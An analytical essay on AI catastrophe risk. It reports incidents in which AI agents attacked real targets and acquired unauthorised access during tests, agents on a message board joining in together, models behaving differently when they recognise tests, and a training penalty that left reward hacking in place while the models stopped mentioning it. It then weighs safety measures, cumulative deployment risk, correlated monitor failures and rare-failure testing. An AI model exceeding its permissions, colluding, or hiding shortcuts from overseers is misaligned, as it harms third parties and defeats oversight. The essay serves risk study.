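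Cotra's "halfway" is an impression, and there is no scale to check it against. One reader of her essay listed ways AI might seize power and doubted that most of them would be available in six months. Another asked why OpenAI hadn't run the test on machines with no internet connection. A critic on LessWrong blamed the test, because the intended method could not beat an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. In this view, the July incident was an ordinary engineering failure with ordinary remedies. But the incident counts against one part of the resilience view. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to give AI power gradually, after it has proved itself in less important jobs, whereas these agents acquired access that nobody had given them.

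Cotra called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Her reason was that the agents had made little effort to hide from people. Agents that tried harder to hide could leave investigators much less evidence.

### A second incident and its replay

Less than two weeks after the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, a similar incident occurred at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to find out what they can do. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI found 19 instances of agents acting without permission on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges between 25 and 28 July. Their targets included real people and organisations. The attempts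 failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

Once again, the testers had accidentally set tasks with no apparent solution. AISI told Cyber Daily that it had not been clear beforehand that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions against such conduct. Yet on 21 July AISI had published a finding that models cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability, and a week later the same tendency surprised its own staff. The detailed account of the Hugging Face attack, with its evidence about impossible tasks, did not come out until 26 August. AISI's testers had only days to learn from the July finding, whereas someone could have told Three Mile Island's operators about Davis-Besse at any time in the eighteen months before their accident.

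In October AISI published a study of why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during the July tests. One possible innocent explanation was that the model had reasonably assumed the target was fake, since it spends much of its time in artificial tests. To check this, AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This should have reduced the attacks if a misunderstanding was the cause, but the attack rate did not fall, so telling the model the facts was evidently not enough to fix the problem. The model might not have believed what it was told, but when asked separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

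Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, as a defender of iterative deployment would hope, but they also said more often that they were in a test. Developers may have made the models better behaved, or the models may have become better at recognising tests. AISI's result fits both explanations, and only the models' behaviour in a situation they took to be real would distinguish the two.

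Progress also varied between companies. On 28 September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The report came more than two months after the Hugging Face break-in, though OpenAI may have done much of the model's training before then. Lessons from a plane crash reach every airline because regulators can ground aircraft that lack the fix, but no equivalent mechanism ensured that lessons from the July break-in spread from one AI developer's training methods to another's.

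On 1 October, AISI described new security measures for its tests and the work it still had to do. OpenAI published plans for a temporary slowdown that included monitoring more of its agents' written reasoning. These are sensible improvements in containment and detection, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Containment limits what an agent can do when it misbehaves, but does not make it less inclined to misbehave.

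### A penalty that hid the evidence

A developer can make matters worse by trying to remove the bad tendency itself. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and Wijk and colleagues used this text to work out why the agents had attacked. An obvious response to alarming reasoning is to penalise it in training. Google had data on the effects of such a penalty from a small training run that was not part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

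The run concerned reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score without doing the task as intended. During training, words about such shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run, after Google hid the reasoning from the process that assigned penalties, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the model to mention shortcuts less.

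If the 26 per cent rise roughly reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start would become 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts would rise from about 11 to 46, while admitted ones would fall from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted only admissions would report a modest improvement, and someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would report a large one, even though the total had risen and the silent shortcuts had quadrupled.

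One small run cannot show how often this happens in large ones. Some researchers also think certain kinds of training on reasoning are safe. A reader in the LessWrong discussion argued that the danger is greatest when developers reward a model for finishing tasks and penalise it for revealing that it cheated, because the best strategy is then to cheat quietly. Rewarding clear reasoning in a separate phase would not create that incentive. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Google learned from a minor failure, as advocates of iterative deployment recommend, but only because someone also measured the shortcuts directly. Without that measurement, the developer would have thought the problem was solved while it was growing.

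### Could safety measures make the last failure worse?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, take the worry about hidden or postponed failures to its limit. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Chalk is safety equipment, but it will not prevent the fall, and with its help she will fall from higher up. A person who cares about her should refuse. Cappelen and colleagues argue that AI safety measures may be like the chalk. They count as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, and make three main assumptions:

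- A safety failure is certain to happen at some point.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the result to be.
- Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.

If all three claims are true, and people should not do what they expect to make things worse, then they should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a puzzle because it seems sound but few will accept its conclusion, and they ask critics to identify the faulty step. They do not extend it to safety measures in general because sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't make scalpels more dangerous over time.

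An optimist denies that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues answer that making disasters rarer doesn't help, because the next one has longer to grow. Safety would have to improve faster than danger increases, and they see three obstacles to that. First, every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment. Second, safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, while causing damage takes no precision. Third, even if people use AI to strengthen their defences, the balance between defence and danger will still fluctuate, and a brief period when danger is ahead could be enough for a disaster.

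These obstacles make failure likely if AI becomes more powerful without end, but people could stop its development and might then avoid failure. Cappelen and colleagues mention that humanity may choose not to build extremely powerful AI, but they leave this possibility for later work. The argument about fluctuation also depends on defence and danger staying closely matched. If defences were far enough ahead of the danger, most fluctuations would do no harm.

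Others deny that a later failure must be worse. They would put a net under the climber, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same fallible people make the net and every other safeguard, and that repairing damage is usually harder than causing it. But they concede that handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher and also let her slow a fall, so she might be better off overall. Some AI safeguards may work like these handles. For example, a company that can cut off an agent's access at once can use that ability both to prevent failures and to limit them.

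Cappelen and colleagues classify a third group of replies, which they call holism, as a challenge to the assumption about delay, but their own example suggests that holism challenges a different assumption. A terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving it does delay the first successful attack and make that attack bigger, but it is still obviously right to save the village. The example therefore refutes the idea that a worse first failure makes for a worse world.

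Some safety work brings failures forward rather than delaying them. Researchers who provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory bring it out while the model is still weak, and investigators who publish their findings make small failures harder to ignore. The comparison with chalk fits Google's training penalty much better, because the penalty removed the visible slips and left the tendency in place. The argument about delay is therefore a useful warning about measures that make AI look safe enough to develop further, but a poor objection to safety work as a whole.

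Whether a safety measure saves lives overall can depend on what people would have learned from the disaster it prevents. Suppose that without the measure, AI soon kills 10,000 people, and the shock permanently ends dangerous development. The measure prevents that disaster, but a later system then has probability *p* of killing all eight billion people. Expected deaths are 10,000 without the measure and 8 billion × *p* with it, so the measure reduces expected deaths only if *p* is below 1 in 800,000.

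Suppose instead that people carry on after the disaster, and that the later risk is *q*. Leaving out the measure then leads to 10,000 + 8 billion × *q* expected deaths. This is the better choice only if *q* is lower than *p* by more than 1 in 800,000, so the disaster would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than the safety measure does. Cappelen and colleagues are sceptical that people would learn enough from one failure to prevent the next, because the same fallible institutions would have to apply the lesson. But that scepticism also weakens their case for an early failure, since people who learn nothing from it will take the same risks again.

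The events of 2026 are a poor guide to how people would react to 10,000 deaths, because the July incidents killed nobody. They do show that a widely publicised failure can lead to investigations, repairs and promises while companies continue to build stronger models. A worse disaster might produce a stronger response, but it might also produce a hurried one aimed at the wrong cause, like the modifications after which the Comet flew for only sixteen days.

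## How does the number of deployments change the reliability required?

Even if people learn enough from small failures to get through the first critical try, more tries will follow. As *On first critical tries in AI alignment* points out, someone may then build an even more powerful AI that could also take over. How safe each deployment has to be therefore depends on how many there will be.

### From one deployment to many

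Let *p* be the per-deployment risk, the probability that one given deployment causes an irreversible failure. The chance of getting through that deployment is 1 − *p*. If deployments are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds for the next, the chance of getting through *n* of them is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The cumulative risk, the probability that at least one of them causes an irreversible failure, is the remainder:

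cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each deployment carries a 1 per cent risk of failure, the cumulative risk is 9.6 per cent after ten deployments and 63 per cent after 100. The risk after 100 deployments is less than 100 per cent because adding the individual risks double-counts cases in which several deployments would have failed.

If people will accept a small total risk *R* over *n* deployments, each deployment can carry a risk of about *R*/*n*, by the same formula. For a total risk of 1 per cent, that limit is about 1 in 10,000 for each of 100 deployments, and about 1 in a million for each of 10,000.

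Engineers in other fields set targets in the same way. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a study of space settlements, starts from a target of a 99 per cent chance of surviving a century, which allows a yearly risk of catastrophe of about 1 in 10,000. It warns that running a prototype for ten years without a catastrophe could not show that the risk is this low. A settlement with a yearly risk of 1 in 100 would still have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years.

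The same study divides the limit further. If a dangerous breakdown starts about once in ten years, a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 allows repairs to fail once in 1,000 breakdowns. An AI developer could divide its limit similarly. If one deployment in 100 goes badly wrong and the limit is 1 in 10,000, containment has to work 99 times out of 100. The model itself would not need to meet the limit, provided that containment really worked that often.

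### What counts as one deployment?

Suppose five developers each release four models a year for ten years, and people want to keep the total risk over the decade to 1 per cent. The limit on risk per unit depends heavily on whether the unit is a release, a copy, a task or a query. The numbers of copies, tasks and queries below are illustrative.

| Unit | Number in ten years | Average risk allowed per unit |
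|---|---|---|
| Year | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One developer's year | 50 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Model release | 200 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Running copy | 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Agent's task, at 1 million a day | 3.65 billion | 1 in 365 billion |
| Query, at 1 billion a day | 3.65 trillion | 1 in 365 trillion |

Every row describes the same total risk, but each limit applies only to its own row. A limit of 1 in a million would be strict for a model release, but at that risk per query, a billion queries a day would produce about 1,000 failures a day.

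The most useful unit to count is whichever one brings a new chance of failure. If training has given a model a dangerous aim, most of the risk comes with its release, and each later query adds little. If the danger is that an unusual request will make a mostly safe model misbehave, every query is a new chance of failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study the second kind of risk in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They note that safety tests typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use answer billions a day.

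Jones and colleagues also let the risk differ between queries. They calculate the chance of at least one failure by multiplying together the chances that each query passes without one, then subtracting the product from 1. A few queries often account for much of this risk. A single query with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a failure adds about as much risk as 10,000 queries with a 1 in a million chance each.

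Tasks are an awkward unit because they vary in length. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a task's length is the time a person would need to do it. An agent that finished half its one-hour tasks would then finish a quarter of its two-hour tasks. It would succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 19 minutes or less, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of under a minute.

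Ord dropped this view in 2026, concluding that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual data cannot establish that either. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90 per cent chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 10 per cent chance. Agents then finish 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and 41 per cent of two-hour tasks. The second hour looks much safer than the first, although the risk never changes within any task. Zhao also found that two AI models made more mistakes on the same early steps when the task had twice as many steps in total, so a long task may be riskier from the start. These are ordinary failures rather than disasters, but they show why a "per task" limit means little unless it specifies the task's length.

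Other industries decide in advance which unit a risk limit applies to. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), US aviation guidance sets its limit per flight-hour and British nuclear guidance sets its limit per plant-year. AI developers often use marginal risk instead, which is the risk a model adds to a baseline, and they choose different baselines. If each developer compares its new model with those already on the market, the baseline can rise with every release. Fifty releases that each added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk would raise it by 5 points in total.

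### Copies that fail together

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, each with a 0.1 per cent risk of failing. If the copies fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If they can fail only because of a flaw they all share, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that all 1,000 fail together and a 99.9 per cent chance that none does. The expected number of failures is one in both cases.

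If one failure is enough for disaster, independent failures are far more dangerous than a shared flaw, with a 63 per cent chance of disaster against 0.1 per cent. The shared flaw is more dangerous if disaster takes many failures at once. For example, if people could contain nine rogue copies but not ten, independent failures would lead to disaster with a probability of about 1 in 9 million, compared with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the shared flaw makes all 1,000 copies fail. Carlsmith's unilateral kind of decisive advantage needs only one agent to turn against people, while his other kinds usually need several.

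Safeguards are also weaker when their failures are correlated. Three monitors that each miss 1 attack in 100 will together miss only 1 in a million if their mistakes are independent. If all three miss the same attacks, they will together still miss 1 in 100. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that similar AI agents may be poor overseers of one another for this reason.

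Programs written separately do not necessarily fail independently. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers at two universities separately wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They ran 48 programs on a million test cases. At least two programs failed on 429 of those cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the instructions.

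Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of the trios never failed. But if the failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed less than once in the million cases, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the trios' failures by a factor of more than 400.

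Buying models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on a question in one large multiple-choice set, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would be a perfect match.

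These figures depend on how much agreement the analyst expects between unrelated models. If a question is misleading, even models with nothing in common may choose the same wrong answer. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the apparent excess of agreement can almost vanish under a different baseline. The baseline matters less to a safety engineer, because an attack that two monitors both miss gets through regardless of why they missed it. Still, none of these studies measured how often AI systems attack people together. The closest evidence is the Hugging Face break-in, where most of the agents on the message board joined in. They shared a model, a situation and a channel for persuading one another, so it would be inaccurate to treat their decisions as hundreds of independent events.

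### Can the risk fall fast enough?

If deployments never stop, a constant risk of failure in each one, however small, makes eventual failure almost certain. If that risk is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure passes 50 per cent after about 7,000 deployments and 99 per cent after about 46,000.

*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) shows that there is some chance of surviving forever only if the risks shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. For example, if the first release of a powerful AI carries a 5 per cent risk and each later release carries half the risk of the one before, the risks (5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on) add up to 10 per cent. The cumulative risk levels off at about 9.7 per cent, and more than half of it comes from the first release.

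The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) quotes a similar calculation by Richard Garwin, the designer of the first hydrogen bomb. If the probability of nuclear war is 1 per cent this year and falls by a fifth every year, the total probability over all time is about 5 per cent.

Failure can be certain eventually even if each release is safer than the last. If the risk is 5 per cent for the first release, half of that for the second, a third of it for the third and so on, the sum of the risks grows without limit, so failure is certain in the end. But it would take more than half a million releases for failure to become more likely than not. Proving that failure is certain eventually is therefore of little use for estimating the risk over the next few decades, when the size of the early risks matters most.

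Whether the risk of AI falls from one release to the next depends on engineering and politics. Better methods and monitoring reduce the risk, but greater ability increases it because the same fault can do more harm in a stronger model. The risk also depends on the number of developers. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a world in which many people or groups could each end civilisation. If civilisation would have a 50 per cent chance of surviving 600 years with a constant number of them, growth of 1 per cent a year in their number would cut the period with the same chance of survival to about 190 years.

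Eubanks's other route to long survival is to keep spare copies. A person who stores a file on one hard drive, adds another each year and replaces any that fail has a 29 per cent chance of keeping the file forever, even if each drive has a 50 per cent chance of failing every year. The drives have to fail independently, because a small constant risk of something that destroys them all, such as a comet strike, makes the loss certain eventually. Humanity has no spare copy, so it would have to rely on Eubanks's alternative, getting steadily better at predicting and avoiding danger. People could also stop taking the risk, which would hold *n* constant.

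### Gambler's ruin

Probability theorists have studied this kind of problem, known as gambler's ruin, for centuries. A gambler with limited money who keeps betting against a far richer opponent will almost certainly go broke, even if every bet is fair. Hellman's 1980s essay *Nuclear War* describes a gambler who doubles her bet after each loss and stops as soon as she wins, a dollar ahead. With $1,023 she can afford ten bets, so each evening she has a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing everything. Hundreds of successful evenings would be normal and would not make the next one safer.

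Hellman compares nuclear deterrence to Russian roulette. Someone who plays once a day with a 600-chamber revolver has a 5 per cent chance of dying in the first month and can expect to last 100 times as long as with six chambers. Hellman argues that the larger revolver only postpones death and that the player has to put down the gun.

The average result of a gamble across many people can obscure the risk of ruin for one person who keeps playing. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) compares the odds for 100 people who go to a casino with the odds for one person who keeps going back. If the 28th person goes broke, the 29th can still play, but a lone gambler who goes broke on day 28 cannot play on day 29. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) distinguishes an expected value, which is an average over many copies of a system that do not affect one another, from a time average, which follows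 one system through its own history. The two averages differ for some gambles.

The economist Tyler Cowen described an extreme bet to the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*. The bet has a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything, and the player can repeat it, double or nothing. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02, so the average after ten rounds is about 1.2. But the chance that anything survives all ten rounds is only about 1 in 840, in which case there are 1,024 Earths. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". Both descriptions fit the arithmetic, and which of them should guide a choice is a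 question of ethics.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) concludes that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable, because those who accept one tiny risk as a "one-off" will accept the next for the same reason. This is a fair warning about precedent, but ten risks of 1 in 10,000 add up to only about 1 in 1,000. Treating ruin as inevitable is therefore justified only if there is reason to expect thousands of such risks.

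### Several developers, one mistake

Several developers can also take the same risk at once if each can deploy without the others' agreement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group in which everybody wants what is best for the world and each member judges independently whether an action would do more good than harm. A harmful action goes ahead if even one member wrongly judges it beneficial. If five AI developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a system is safe to deploy, the chance that at least one deploys it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

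Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, when the country had virtually no wild rabbits. He reportedly thought that a few could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. His release was enough to cause this damage, even though many people before him could have released rabbits and had not.

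A cautious developer can allow for the curse by asking how good a deployment would have to look to justify going ahead if everyone else had decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that even in a group of four, each member should demand a much more favourable estimate than someone deciding alone. The group can also vote. If the five developers follow the majority, a wrong deployment requires at least three of them to be wrong, and the chance of one falls from 41 per cent to 0.9 per cent. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause some genetic engineering research until they could discuss its safety together.

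Both figures hold only if the developers' mistakes are independent. If all five developers trust the same misleading test, there is a 10 per cent chance that all of them are wrong, and voting does not help. Competition can make matters worse than in the model, where nobody gains from going first. Bostrom and colleagues also acknowledge that many people in history were right to defy their peers, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. But people can usually respond to a mistaken leak or invention, so those cases are weak support for letting any one developer take an irreversible risk.

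### What if nobody knows *p*?

The main objection to these calculations is that they assume that *p* is known and constant. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within ten years "a mathematical certainty". The Strategist's article argues that such forecasts wrongly treat history as a series of independent coin flips. Nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides the year before. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) points out that there is little empirical evidence behind anyone's probability of AI catastrophe.

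Uncertainty about *p* also affects how risk accumulates. *The role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty in quantifying AI-Xrisk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reconsiders its author's earlier claim that an AI with a 5 per cent chance of destroying the world in one month would have about a 95 per cent chance of doing so in five years. That follows if each month carries an independent 5 per cent risk. But the 5 per cent may instead express doubt about what sort of system the AI is. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the AI will destroy the world in its first month and a 95 per cent chance that it never will, the risk after five years is still 5 per cent.

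In most real cases, failure is partly a matter of chance and *p* itself is also uncertain. Using the average value of an uncertain but fixed *p* always overstates the cumulative risk over multiple deployments. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that *p* is zero and a 50 per cent chance that it is 1 per cent. The average is 0.5 per cent, which would give a cumulative risk of 39 per cent after 100 deployments. But if *p* is 1 per cent, the cumulative risk is 63 per cent, and there is only a 50 per cent chance of that, so the correct figure is 32 per cent. It can never rise above 50 per cent, however many deployments there are, because there is a 50 per cent chance that *p* is zero.

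Using only the most likely value of *p*, the probability of failure per deployment, can badly understate the cumulative risk. Suppose a developer is 99 per cent sure that *p* is 1 in a million but allows a 1 per cent chance that some basic assumption is wrong and *p* is 1 in 100. If *p* is 1 in a million, the cumulative risk after 100 deployments is 0.01 per cent. Including the 1 per cent chance of error raises it to about 0.64 per cent, nearly all of which comes from the possibility that the developer is wrong.

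It may still be possible to set limits on an unknown probability. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hellman rules out a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war per day, because war would then be almost certain within a year. He also rejects a risk of 1 in a million per year, because it would mean that deterrence could last for about a million years. AI has no comparable record, but some limits hold without one. Whether or not failures are correlated, the cumulative risk of several deployments is at least the largest single risk and at most the sum of the risks. For 100 releases with a 0.1 per cent risk each, the cumulative risk is between 0.1 and 10 per cent. A developer that keeps the risk of each of *n* releases below *R*/*n* therefore keeps the cumulative risk within *R*, even if failures are correlated. A developer that wants a looser limit for each release needs evidence that the releases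 share most of their risk, or that the risk is falling fast enough to keep the total within *R*.

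## Can testing show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough?

A limit on per-deployment risk is useful only if someone can check whether a system meets it. The most direct check is to run the system many times and count the failures. When a single failure would be fatal, the count has to be zero, so the usefulness of testing depends on how low a failure rate can be inferred from a record with no failures.

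### Testing without a failure

By the formula for cumulative risk, a system that fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials has a 5 per cent chance of passing them all when *p* is about 3/*n*, and a smaller chance when *p* is higher. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For example, 300 trials without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 100.

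Civil aviation's best-known target is far stricter, at less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, think this is not unreasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But to show with 95 per cent confidence that equipment meets the target, engineers would have to run it for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

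Testing works better for modest targets. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of software that acts only on demand, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. If it handles 4,602 test demands correctly, engineers can be 99 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. This holds only if testers notice every failure and the test cases come up exactly as often as they will in service.

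In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see one failure at aviation's level of reliability. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years, and the systems were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

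Finding and fixing faults does not reach the target failure rate much sooner. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them lowers the failure rate less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would give engineers confidence that it hadn't.

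Littlewood and Strigini also argue that someone who knows nothing about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give even odds that it will last another 1,000. To give even odds on a million hours after the same test, that person must have expected roughly a million failure-free hours from the start, so nearly all the confidence would have come from something other than the test.

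AI testers have an advantage over Butler and Finelli's engineers because models are easy to copy. A million copies could complete 3 billion hours of testing in about four months. But easy copying also increases use of the model. To be 95 per cent confident that the total risk of a catastrophic failure in future use is below 1 per cent, testers need about 300 failure-free trials for every future use. For a service that will answer a billion queries a day for ten years, testing at a billion queries a day would take about 3,000 years.

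When the risk comes from releasing a model rather than from each query, the relevant trials are earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging a development method by its record: after *n* successes in *n* attempts, someone who started in ignorance should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe models, the chance that the eleventh is unsafe would be about 8 per cent. But a model counts as a trial only if it was capable of causing an irreversible failure, so there may have been no relevant trials so far. In that case the formula gives a chance of one half, which reflects only the lack of evidence and shouldn't be read as a forecast.

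### Forecasting a language model's rarest answers

Researchers who study language models try to learn more from each trial than whether the model passed. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may produce many refusals and then a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer will show the unwanted behaviour. A query that has produced only refusals might still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, which testers can treat as a kind of near miss.

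They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, to forecast how bad the worst query will be in a much larger set. The calculation has four steps, where *r* is the elicitation probability.

1. Convert each *r* into a score, *s* = −ln(−ln *r*), which rises as *r* rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln *S*(*s*) = *as* + *b*, where *S*(*s*) is the fraction of queries that score above *s*.
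3. Find the score that one query in *n* will exceed. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives *Q*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.
4. Convert that score back into a probability, *r* = exp(−exp(−*Q*(*n*))).

On this scale, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln *r* by the same factor, which is 1.5 in the invented figures below.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | Source |
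|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about chemicals and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. A simpler baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores missed by 2.4 powers of ten, a factor of about 250. The new method was within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error, and they made up 34 per cent of the new method's forecasts,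 compared with 72 per cent of the baseline's.

A different approach estimates how often a model will give a harmful answer to one particular query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling, which deliberately makes a rare event more common and then corrects the estimate for that change. They create a less safe version of the model and collect its answers. They weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it, divided by the less safe version's probability. The sum of these weights, divided by the total number of answers collected, estimates how often the original model would answer harmfully.

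Suppose the altered version gives a harmful answer half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The original's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the altered version would contain about 250 harmful ones, while 500 from the original would probably contain none. In the experiments, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

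Angell and colleagues also show how much a test can miss if it samples only one answer per query. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without trying to get round the safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. These figures are weak evidence about the much larger models that companies sell in 2026, but any developer that samples one answer per query could miss harmful answers in the same way.

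Importance sampling requires the altered model to fail in the same ways as the original. If the original has a rare failure that the altered version almost never produces, the estimate will probably be too low, and the sample will not show the error. The method also relies on another AI to judge which answers are harmful, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause harm that this judge would not detect.

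### When the test differs from real use

Both methods can predict what happens in deployment only if the test queries resemble the real ones. Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a request without changing its meaning sometimes shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For one request to the model Phi-4, the probability rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

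A small test set can also miss a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied Jones and colleagues' method to toxic prompts from real users, and forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the method works only if the straight line continues far beyond the test data and the test set includes the kinds of query that will turn out worst. In their example, one prompt in a hundred million triggers a fault. A million test prompts would probably miss it, but ten billion prompts in deployment would trigger it about a hundred times.

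Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to fail more predictably, so that forecasts from small tests are more accurate. In two artificial settings, this training cut the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60. But developers can train on a rare kind of query only if they have examples of it, so the method offers little protection against a danger nobody has thought of.

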